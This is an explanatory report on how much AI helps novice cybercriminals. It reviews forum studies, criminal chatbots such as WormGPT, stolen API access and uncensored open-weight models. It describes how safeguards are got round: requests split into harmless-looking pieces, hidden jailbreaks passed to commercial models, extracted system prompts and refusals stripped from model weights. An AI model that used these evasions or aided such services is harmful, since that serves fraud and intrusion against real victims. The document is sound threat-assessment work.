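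Safeguards are the other part of the explanation. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes, but these were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers. Hughes and colleagues, who are critical of the AI industry, say they found compelling evidence for its safeguards, a result they call possibly counterintuitive. A determined person can get past the safeguards, but having to do so repeatedly keeps many people from building anything large on top of a jailbroken model.

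They suggest measuring this by tracking prices on the forums. Some members sold fake nude images of real people, at $1 for one picture and $40 for 50. Customers had a reason to pay only if making the images themselves was difficult, so the price over time could indicate how well safeguards were working. Nobody seems to have tracked prices this way for hacking, but it might be a cheaper test of novice uplift than an experiment with volunteers.

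Forum members kept asking for jailbreaks for years, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that existing scripts already gave novices everything AI could offer. Hughes and colleagues point out that some of this was curiosity, and that people enjoyed getting an AI to talk about forbidden subjects. But if safeguards explain even part of the small benefit to novices, the finding applies only to models with safeguards, and the same models without them might help novices a good deal more.

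### Spam and low-level fraud

Forum members made their clearest gains from AI in schemes that need little hacking. Many make money from websites built only to rank highly in Google and earn advertising revenue, and they used AI to fill these sites with text. Others used it to write e-books, run social media bots or produce pictures for fake profiles. The returns were small, often a few hundred dollars a week, and members still had to do a lot of copying, editing and disguising to avoid detection by the platforms.

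Members also used AI in romance scams and in a related business in which a seller poses as a sexual partner online. Some tried to talk to more victims at once, while others used cloned voices and altered photographs to be more convincing to a few. One user thought that if 5,000 forum members tried to copy a scheme built around an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

AI also damaged the businesses that adopted it. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from the spam websites, and some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead of to them. Cheaper production also brings in more sellers. If 100 people share $50,000 a week from a scheme, each earns $500, but if AI draws in 400 more and the total stays the same, each earns $100. Five times as many people are then committing fraud, and none of them is doing well. This could easily look like failure on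 a forum, where people talk about their income, even if the public is receiving far more spam.

A halt trigger based on "cybercrime" would include these gains, while one based on breaking into computer systems would exclude nearly all of them.

OpenAI has found the same pattern among professional scammers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages to its targets and keep records of its workers' debts and fines. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. The article does not describe the network breaking into any computers.

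### After Claude caught on

Hughes and colleagues first collected data up to December 2025, then extended the collection to 10 July 2026 because AI coding had changed quickly in the meantime. The extension added about 77,000 threads, bringing the total to 175,290. It added roughly 11,000 threads a month, compared with about 2,600 a month in the earlier period. Much of the rise probably reflects greater interest in AI, but changes in the collection could account for some of it.

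From January 2026, many forum members adopted Claude for vibe coding, much as legitimate programmers did. They used it mainly for the ordinary software a criminal business needs, such as websites and bots, and much less for attack tools. AI-written code became normal on the fraud forums, but members of programming forums still looked down on it and claimed to recognise it by its style. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that safeguards were still improving.

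Beginners often complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful out of the new tools, and people who had built projects with AI increasingly struggled to maintain code they didn't understand. Scammers exploited the demand by selling beginners fake access to Claude.

Other complaints suggest that AI may have helped some novices. Since January, members have often announced that they had finished a piece of software with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. If some of them could not have written the software alone, AI did give them a new ability, but Hughes and colleagues do not report how skilled they were. Software prices were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce, so a person newly able to produce a program had many competitors.

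The weak job market could produce more attackers. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may be unemployment, if it pushes trained programmers into fraud and hacking. A halt trigger based on novice uplift would miss this, because the new criminals would not be novices.

The researchers conclude that only skilled people used the new coding tools effectively, but they have weaker evidence for this than for their earlier conclusions. They read 575 threads from the extension, and the language model had chosen all but 27 of them. They had found this kind of sample misleading when they used it alone for the earlier period. This selection may make successful vibe coders easier to find, since the language model was looking for those threads. But it makes the broader picture of 2026 much less certain, and 575 threads are a small part of the threads on the forums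 in those months.

### Who mentions AI in a fraud forum?

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied a single forum, Dread, over a longer period. Dread is an English-language discussion site on the dark web, organised like Reddit into boards by subject. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related boards, dated from February 2018 to January 2026, and sorted the boards by the stage of fraud each one serves. They then searched for 32 AI-related terms.

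| Stage of the fraud | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools and hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, from 1.4 a month to 29, but they made up only 0.3% of everything on the boards, and 62% of them were on the hacking board. The first mention on the banking board came 18 months after the release, and the first on the money-laundering board came after 27. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that their results only partly support the common belief that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

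The forum's structure supports the argument that skill in one task is not enough. Nearly 72% of the 50,761 accounts posted about only one stage, while the 8.8% that took part in three or more stages wrote almost half of everything posted. A fraud needs stolen data, a method, sometimes a false identity, and a way to take the money out, so a chatbot that explains hacking well leaves the other parts undone. The remaining accounts typically posted twice and disappeared within a day. They could be novices who gave up or people who got the answer they needed and left, and the data don't show which.

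The figures measure how much members talk about AI, which can differ widely from how much they use it. Someone who has ChatGPT write a phishing message has no reason to mention it when asking how to launder the proceeds. The list of search terms is also narrow, consisting mostly of product names. It omits DeepSeek, the model family most common among ARTEX attackers, and the bare word "AI", so the count would miss a post that said "I got AI to do it".

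The claim about delay also rests on small numbers. If people on the banking and laundering boards had mentioned AI at the same rate as those on the fraud-methods boards, there would have been about 30 mentions in total instead of 8. The gap is probably real, but the timing of the first mention in a quiet forum depends heavily on chance. The false-identity boards also mentioned AI at about the same rate as the fraud-methods boards, so AI was less confined to the early stages than the conclusion suggests. Sundriyal and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether AI is of little use to working fraudsters, hasn't reached them yet, or is something fraudsters prefer not to discuss in a semi-public place.

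### OpenAI's verdict: faster, but nothing new

OpenAI, whose models criminals use, has supported the sceptical view. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company had broken up more than 40 networks since February 2024 and had found no evidence of new tactics, or that its models gave attackers novel offensive capabilities. OpenAI wrote in its summary that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". In WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, says that every case showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

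The three hacking cases in the October 2025 account show how this happened. A Russian-speaking malware developer used several accounts to write and fix code that steals passwords and controls other people's computers. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows. Korean-speaking operators, whose activity resembled a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, used each account for one technical task. Chinese-speaking operators wrote phishing emails in several languages and worked on their own malware.

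OpenAI called the Chinese-speaking operators technically competent but unsophisticated. They discussed the details of encrypting their malware's messages but used a single fixed key. They polished the tone of their phishing emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures. AI had improved their writing and code, but they still lacked the judgement to notice the remaining mistakes. This matches what forum members said about novices.

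The Russian case also suggests why safeguards may hold back novices more than experts. If a chatbot refuses to produce a complete malicious program but supplies the ordinary parts, it helps people who know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, but not those who can only ask for the finished program.

None of the three cases clearly involved a novice, so the verdict provides little direct evidence about novices. It also depends on what counts as new. OpenAI compared its models' help with what attackers could have found in public sources. That is a sensible test for professionals, who can find and use such sources, but a novice who can't follow a public guide may still succeed when a chatbot explains each step.

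OpenAI's later publications have mostly dealt with other subjects. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers romance scams, fake law firms, influence campaigns and an operation aimed at American officials, but no malware cases. One finding does support the sceptics. An influence campaign used AI to make a batch of posts that drew anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, and the popularity of the posting account seemed to matter more than the AI. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the user's later reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without it. But a well-staffed organisation can do without a chatbot's help in a way that a novice working alone cannot.

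In October 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* covered two more influence operations, neither of which involved hacking. One had placed almost 100 articles by invented journalists.

The October 2025 verdict is therefore best read as a judgement about the models and attackers of that time. Later accounts neither repeat nor withdraw it. In an undated plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI describes attackers who already use AI to improve phishing, automate their search for targets and develop malware faster. These are gains in speed more than ability, so they are compatible with the earlier verdict. But the tone has changed, and OpenAI treats the worldwide spread of advanced hacking ability as almost certain. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, told reporters in 2025 that "in the world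 of AI, evolution moves fast". A year-old verdict should therefore carry less weight now.

### Would successful novices be visible?

Hughes and colleagues accept that successful criminals may not share methods that work, but argue that forums also reward people for talking. Sellers need to advertise, members gain status by showing off, and AI was such a popular subject that anyone with a reliable way to make beginners capable would have had eager customers. In the past, new criminal tools quickly led to guides, add-ons and paid support, but the researchers found almost none of that for AI-assisted hacking. Where AI did help, as with spam, members discussed it openly.

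This is a good reply to the claim that many novices have become capable attackers, but a much weaker reply to the claim that a few have. Suppose 100 forum members had used AI to carry out attacks beyond their own skills, and one in ten had posted about it. That would make ten threads among 97,895. The 600 threads that the researchers drew without the language model would probably include none of them, so finding them would depend on the language model's selection or on luck.

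A lack of discussion about AI on a forum is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that AI has failed or that everybody uses it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may have been because the methods worked and people no longer needed advice. They attribute a similar decline in discussion of criminal chatbots to disappointment. Both explanations may be correct, since they come from reading the threads as well as counting them. On Dread, posts about AI attracted no more replies than other posts on the hacking board, and Sundriyal and colleagues concluded that AI had become routine there.

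Open forums also leave out professional groups, which talk in private, but for a question about novices, the absence of beginners who went elsewhere is a bigger problem. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube, and found forum members complaining about falling traffic and an ageing membership. They argue that forums are still among the big active markets, so a real change elsewhere should have spread to them.

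AI could weaken that answer. Beginners used to need forums to ask questions, but a chatbot now answers faster and without ridicule. The novices AI helped most would then be the least likely to appear in the data. Hughes and colleagues would reply that novices still want company, and the forums' continuing activity partly supports this. But nobody has followed individual beginners to see who stays away from the forums.

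The most serious limit of this evidence may be its age. Hughes and colleagues cite as support a trial from early 2025 in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, and coding tools have improved a great deal since then. Most of their close reading covers the period before 2026, when a typical user still copied code out of a chat window. An AI agent removes some of the obstacles that stopped beginners then, because it can run a program, read the error and try again without the user understanding what went wrong. The researchers did look for agent use, and up to July 2026 they found members using agents mainly for routine administration and for bots. They found no market for AI services that would run botnets or other criminal infrastructure.

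They also argued that if AI were really making novices capable, tools and services built on it would start to appear in the criminal market, which would be a reason to revise this view. ARTEX, which attackers took up just after the forum data end, is at least partly that kind of product. It combines ready-made hacking tools with outside AI models, so a novice no longer has to choose between an old script and a chatbot. There is no evidence yet on whether the beginners on the forums have taken it up, or whether they get any further with it than they did with Claude.

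## What criminal chatbots sell and how well they work

Criminal chatbots are chatbot services sold or shared for crime. The best known are WormGPT and FraudGPT, which both appeared in 2023. Their sellers promised malware, phishing emails and hacking advice without refusals, for around $100 a month. If such products work as advertised, a novice can buy much of what a skilled hacker knows, and the researchers who read the forums have missed something important. The adverts don't show whether the products work, because a seller may have no product or may pass on answers from an ordinary chatbot that the customer could have used directly.

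### WormGPT and the services that took its name

*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) traces the WormGPT brand to March 2023, when a programmer announced the chatbot on a hacking forum. He released it in June, running on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The leading models of the time had hundreds of billions.

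The programmer promised customers help with anything illegal, but he told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from a jailbroken ChatGPT, except that he had given it a large collection of extra data. By the time of the article, he was blocking customers' requests about ransomware and financial crime. He was 23, lived in Portugal and had sold data-stealing software before. He and his partners closed WormGPT on 8 August 2023, the day the article came out, and blamed the publicity.

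Other sellers had already copied the idea. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, followed nine underground markets and forums and saw adverts for criminal chatbots rise from two to twelve between July and August 2023. Many later sellers reused the WormGPT name. Simonovich examined two new WormGPTs, advertised in October 2024 and February 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a third, WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025, and KawaiiGPT, a free rival that appeared in July 2025.

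In 2026 the trade was busy and unstable. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes most of the smaller brands as throwaway labels that let a seller start again after a takedown or a failure. A Russian security specialist quoted in Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) puts a standard subscription at $20 to $50 a month and a premium one at $200 to $350, with a few sellers asking $1,000. At the low end, @IT's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える？* describes MessiahGPT, which costs $8 a month after 50 free messages.

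| Service | Price | Known users | Who gives the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | €60–100 a month | About 200 paying customers | Price from Simonovich, users from the creator via KrebsOnSecurity |
| A second WormGPT (October 2024) | Not given | About 7,500 members of its Telegram channel | Simonovich |
| KawaiiGPT (July 2025) | Free | Over 500 registered users | The creator, via Unit 42 |
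| WormGPT 4 (September 2025) | $50 a month or $220 for life | 571 subscribers to its Telegram channel | Unit 42 |
| Another WormGPT (reported December 2026) | Not given | Over 4,000 accounts, about 200 of them paying | Vedomosti |

These numbers are small, and most of the people counted never paid. *WormGPT* (Dissent, 2023), a post on a blog about data breaches, reports that the original WormGPT gained more than 5,000 Telegram subscribers in a week, but its creator counted roughly 200 customers. Telegram followers can include journalists, police and curious onlookers. In January 2026 the security company Group-IB found at least three sellers with a little over 1,000 users between them. The largest figure is over 19,000 users, for a public website that used the WormGPT name. It comes from what somebody claimed was the site's database, according to SOCRadar, a company that monitors criminal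 forums. If one in twenty of those users paid, as in the service that *Vedomosti* describes, the site had about 950 customers.

Lin and colleagues also found 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, made to two WormGPT cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They call this sum staggering, but WormGPT's creator said he had done only about a third of the work, so several people presumably shared the money. At least one payment arrived five weeks after WormGPT had closed.

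### Which model does the work?

Sellers of criminal chatbots have little reason to build their own AI models. They can pass each customer's question to a commercial model such as Gemini or Grok, along with a hidden jailbreak, and charge for the answer. They can also run an open-weight model under a new name. With more effort, they can retrain an open-weight model on criminal material, as WormGPT's creator claimed to have done.

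To find out which model a service used, Lin and colleagues read the seller's program where they had a copy, and for other services they watched the data passing between the service and its user. This left some doubt about three services, so they trained a classifier to recognise models by how they write. They used 15,114 answers from six candidate models, and the classifier was right about 87% of the time. Its results for the three services matched the other evidence. It could choose only among the six candidates, so it would have misidentified any service that ran on a different model.

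Simonovich got his two WormGPTs to reveal their hidden instructions. One chatbot's output identified its underlying model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The other had instructions not to answer like the standard version of Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and its output included technical details that fit Mixtral's design. Chatbots often misidentify themselves, so these details make the second identification more convincing.

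Sellers' claims about their models are often false. Xanthorox costs $300 a month, and its seller says it runs a private model on the seller's own machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro, found strong signs that it was secretly sending requests to mainstream models, including Google's. They also report that KawaiiGPT, whose makers call it custom-built, relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and a group at ITMO University examined the WormGPT with 4,000 accounts. They found that it ran on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and that the promised viruses that rewrite their own code did not exist.

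Ciancaglini and Sancho found no criminal service running a model that criminals had built themselves. They attribute this to cost, since training a competitive model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and expertise. The $28,325 from WormGPT would have covered little of that, and criminals can use models that legitimate companies have already paid to develop. Running an existing open-weight model is much cheaper than training one, but Ciancaglini and Sancho judge that none of the uncensored ones available to download is as powerful as a customised Gemini. Sellers therefore have a reason to prefer commercial models as long as they can jailbreak them.

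Group-IB's account seems to conflict with this. A press article reposted on SoylentNews says the company found sellers hosting their own models, out of sight of any AI developer. Both accounts can be true if those sellers host open-weight models that somebody else trained. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, supports that reading. It found 32 forum listings that named such models, 20 of which promoted finished applications, including WormGPT.

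A criminal chatbot that only passes on another model's answers can't be more capable than that model. Customers pay for a jailbreak that the seller keeps working, for anonymity, and for not having to set anything up. This may still be useful to a novice who can't keep finding new jailbreaks. But the uplift is the difference between the model refusing and answering, and it is smaller for anyone who can get an uncensored model free.

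A service that resells commercial models improves whenever its supplier releases a better model and the seller finds a way past the new model's safeguards. A training halt would limit how far the service could improve this way.

### The Malla tests

The only systematic academic test of criminal chatbots, by Lin and colleagues, covers 2023. It counted 212 services, but only 14 were for sale. The other 198 were free chatbots that people had set up on two public websites for hosting AI applications. The researchers identified eight underlying models across the 212 services. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, powered 174 of the free chatbots.

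The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial services, paying for seven. They took 31 requests from the sellers' adverts and sent each one to all nine services three times. Software then checked the answers. Malicious code counted as a success if it compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a program, and antivirus tools did not flag it. A phishing email had to be easy to read and get past a spam filter. A phishing site had to display in a browser without security tools flagging it.

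| Service | Price in 2023 | Malicious code | Phishing emails | Phishing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
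| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| Free chatbots (average on each website) | Free | 25–29% | 4–5% | 20–21% |

The nine paid services averaged about 35% for code, 16% for emails and 25% for sites. Price was a poor guide to quality. DarkGPT cost less than a dollar and wrote far better code than BadGPT, which cost $120 a month. The figures for emails and sites are rough because each comes from at most 15 answers. The requests probably made the services look better than they are, because sellers are unlikely to advertise with examples that fail.

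Two security professionals reviewed 30 of the code samples that passed these checks and found that four were harmless. In a harder test, the researchers asked the services for programs that would attack two specific, publicly known flaws in call-centre software. The services produced 50 programs, 22 of which compiled, and none of the 22 worked against a real copy of the software. Some only printed a description of the flaw. The researchers then ran 39 compiled programs, including these 22, against a training site full of deliberately weak software, and seven succeeded. So some services could reproduce a general type of attack but could not adapt it to a real target, which a novice can't do alone.

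The chatbots look even worse at phishing. Lin and colleagues showed 83 American adults emails and websites, some written by the chatbots, some taken from real phishing campaigns before GPT-3.5, and some harmless. The participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of the older ones. For websites the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants also mistook more than a third of the harmless emails for phishing, and the test hid senders' addresses, which often give phishing away. Even so, a novice in 2023 would probably have fooled more people by copying an old phishing email than by paying for a chatbot to write a new one.

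Lin and colleagues still consider the services a serious threat, partly because they are cheap. The most expensive chatbot in their study cost $199 a month, while one ready-made worm, a program that spreads by itself, cost $399. But the worm's buyer gets a finished program, while the chatbot's customer has to find out which answers work. The researchers didn't write attacks by hand for comparison or give the chatbots to beginners, so the success rates don't measure how much the chatbots help novices.

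By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked, and the four that had written the best malicious code were all gone. Three of those had run on older OpenAI models and stopped working when OpenAI retired the models in January as part of routine maintenance.

### What researchers have tested since

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on this scale, which matters because the underlying models have changed. Most services in 2023 ran on GPT-3.5, and a seller whose jailbreak keeps working on a 2026 model is offering something much more capable. The 2023 success rates are probably too low for today's better services, but they could still be about right for the many that run on small or old models.

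Later tests are closer to demonstrations. Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a program that would lock every PDF file on a Windows computer, and it wrote one, along with a ransom note. Unit 42's report calls the program functional in one passage and rudimentary in another. KawaiiGPT wrote a fake bank email, a program for entering another machine on a network, and a program for stealing saved emails. Unit 42 concedes that the network program contains nothing very new, and it does not report trying any of the programs on a defended system. It says a novice could now deploy a complete ransomware operation and concentrate on breaking into the target, but breaking in may well be the hardest part for a novice.

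Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports a similar test, in which the company Resecurity tried an assistant that anyone can use without an account. The assistant wrote malicious programs, but some larger tasks took three to five minutes, which Resecurity attributes to limited computing power. That delay would be a minor nuisance to a patient novice.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) is a broader test of ordinary commercial chatbots, which matter here because so many criminal services resell them. It put questions about fraud and cybercrime to current models, scored how far somebody could act on the answers, and rated 88.5% of the answers low. Simple ways round the safeguards got more answers, but rarely ones with much practical use. The paper says that a more determined user might do better, and that future tests should compare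 people with and without the models. Its results therefore describe what a user gets with little effort from a model with its safeguards on, and criminal chatbots promise to remove those safeguards.

### Buyers who got nothing

Some customers of criminal chatbots never get a working one. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service called BLACKHATGPT. The services' websites promised to send access automatically, but nothing arrived. Forum members reported the same experience. Talos, Cisco's security research team, negotiated with FraudGPT's seller and eventually received a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency in return for a program to get past the login page. Talos concluded that the seller had no working product and found several other buyers the seller had cheated.

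Rapid7, by contrast, calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy and says most buyers use it to organise fraud and have little interest in writing complex malware. It reports no test of the product and no customer count. Different people may have used the name to sell products at different times. Either way, a novice looking for FraudGPT would have had trouble telling a real service from a fake one.

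Novices are easy to cheat. Specialists quoted in *Vedomosti* say that beginners are the main market, and that some don't know about free models and think they are buying something unique. They add that a person who has bought a tool for crime is unlikely to go to the police for a refund. Sellers may also be careless with customers' details. The alleged WormGPT leak included email addresses and payment data.

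Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) reports on an academic study of 163 discussions across 21 forums in the first seven months of 2025. Fifty of the discussions were about selling, requesting or reviewing criminal AI products, and the most common names were WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT. Members argued about quality and worried that the services were recording them. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist who co-wrote the study, suggests tracking how many criminal products are advertised as using AI, but warns that advertising does not mean adoption. Forum users were mostly disappointed with the products, as the Cambridge researchers found.

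The companies behind these warnings also sell protection. Unit 42's article promotes the company's AI security assessment, and Simonovich's ends with a list of Cato products to use. Their strongest statements also go beyond their evidence. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that the barrier to entry has collapsed, but later in the same review they doubt that everyday criminals have the technical ability to exploit AI as state-backed hackers do. Findings that go against the companies' interest, such as that an expensive private model was really Gemini, deserve more trust than their warnings.

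### Stolen and resold accounts

Many criminals skip the branded chatbots and use ordinary commercial models through other people's accounts. They buy stolen logins or stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a company's model at the key owner's expense. In the 163 forum discussions, ChatGPT appeared in more than half of those that mentioned any legal AI product, and some members offered stolen or resold premium accounts. Rapid7 says that criminals at the cheap end of the market often default to free tools and stolen access.

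The trade has become quite organised. @IT reports that the security company Trellix saw an automated service buying stolen Claude sessions in the first half of 2026, at prices based on the subscription type and remaining allowance. Sellers advertised access to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6, and one offered to relay requests to official models at 65% below the official price. Trellix could not confirm what many of the products it saw could do.

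Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a study by the security company Bitsight of 16 forums from February to August 2026. Discussion of AI grew by 45%, while mentions of branded chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT fell by 8.7%. One seller offered an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in other people's systems and runs on stolen keys, so the keys' owners pay for the scans. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify the number, and turning a possible weakness into a break-in takes much more work.

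Stolen access may matter more than branded chatbots because it gives attackers better models. The buyer gets the current commercial model, while a subscriber to a criminal chatbot may unknowingly get Mistral-7B. The buyer can also connect the model to an AI agent, which few branded chatbots offer. Somebody else pays for the model's use, which removes the cost that Google's analysts named as a main barrier for attackers who want the best models. The hacktivist who broke into at least 14 organisations used stolen access to Claude, and no comparable attack by a WormGPT customer is on record.

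Stolen access has limits for a novice. Help Net Security says that the scanning agent sidesteps the AI developers' safety training, but a stolen key by itself changes only who pays and whose account the developer bans. The model still refuses the same requests unless the attacker also has a jailbreak. Developers can also cancel a key as soon as they notice the abuse. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that malware that calls a commercial model while it runs stops working when the AI developer cancels its key.

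Resold access can also be fake. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers of commercial models, whose services people also use for ordinary purposes, and found large differences in performance between the resold models and the official versions. Some did not behave like the models they were sold as. Bitsight found a reseller charging $0.053 for an amount of text that costs $1.12 from the official supplier of GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. The reseller may have found a cheaper way to run GLM, or may have been supplying a worse model under the same name. A beginner would struggle to notice the difference, for much the same reason that beginners pay for relabelled free models.

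## What uncensored open-weight models give novices

A developer can cancel a stolen key or ban a resold account, but it can't take back an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. If any useful hacking help can no longer be withdrawn, it is in these models. Some of them are uncensored, meaning that somebody has altered them so they no longer refuse requests. How much they help a novice depends on how capable they are and whether a beginner can run them well enough to attack anyone.

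### Why nobody can recall the files

A downloaded model runs on the user's machine and sends nothing back, so the developer can't see what people ask it or add filters. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old file still works. When OpenAI retired its older models, three of the criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested stopped working. A chatbot running on a downloaded model would have kept working. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

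Developers often train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the model files can remove the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so. Novices don't need the skill, because other people post altered versions for free.

The altered models also spread quickly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Compression lets a model run on an ordinary computer. The people who compress the models are mostly not the people who altered them, so deleting an original leaves the copies in place.

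Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, so a website could remove many copies by closing a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, which probably made some models harder for a beginner to find. But other accounts and websites also hold copies, and anyone who had already downloaded a file still has it.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, and users can give it newer information, so it may stay useful to attackers even after software makers fix the flaws covered in its training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of this on its page *Open-weight models*. In October 2026, its researchers gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3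 turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The researchers were specialists, so the test doesn't show what a novice could do with the model.

### Counting models and downloads

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, and 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals. Much of the difference arises because *Consiglieres in the Shadow* included copies, blends and models that had never learned to refuse, while 10a Labs separated out the copies and looked for deliberate alteration. Both numbers are estimates. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the pages it found, and it counted pages, several of which may hold the same model.

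Twenty-five of the 11,598 models had more than a million downloads each, and one of them, Mistral-7B, had over 19 million. Many people build on this general-purpose model for ordinary reasons, but it also powered one of the WormGPT services. The download count doesn't separate malicious uses like that from ordinary ones such as student projects.

Download counts don't measure criminal use. One person may download the same file many times, and one download may serve thousands of customers. Most people who want a model without refusals may want it for something other than hacking, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that erotic role-play was among the main uses even on underground forums. Download counts also don't show how many copies are running, or how many run on machines that strangers can reach over the internet, which a novice might use without owning suitable hardware.

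Finished applications are a better guide to what people do with the models, though still a rough one. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a website for sharing code, that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and the other 75% as ambiguous. About 16% were cybersecurity tools, which both professional testers and criminals use.

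Most of these applications seem to have attracted little interest. Together, the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars from GitHub users, or seven each on average. Low use would limit the harm from malicious applications, and 10a Labs does not connect the 411 malicious ones to victims.

The supply of uncensored models is growing much faster than novices need. People published about 89 new ones a month until November 2025, when a tool automated much of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. New applications had already begun to increase in mid-2025, which 10a Labs attributes to software that made the models easier to install. If that is right, the number of models is a poor measure of the danger from novices, because one model that is easy to run helps a beginner more than many that are hard to run.

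### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Researchers often express the gap as the number of months between the release of an open model and that of a closed model that performs about as well. For example, an open model released in June that matches a closed model from February is four months behind.

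AISI measured this lag for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave them 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks called for a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for more than ten years in the field. AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

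On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. On the range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it came out. AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. AISI gives its range results less weight, though, because it has fewer ranges than tasks. In 2025 the overall lag was 6 to 10 months.

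AISI warns that its tests covered only hacking and don't support conclusions about other abilities. It also says the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

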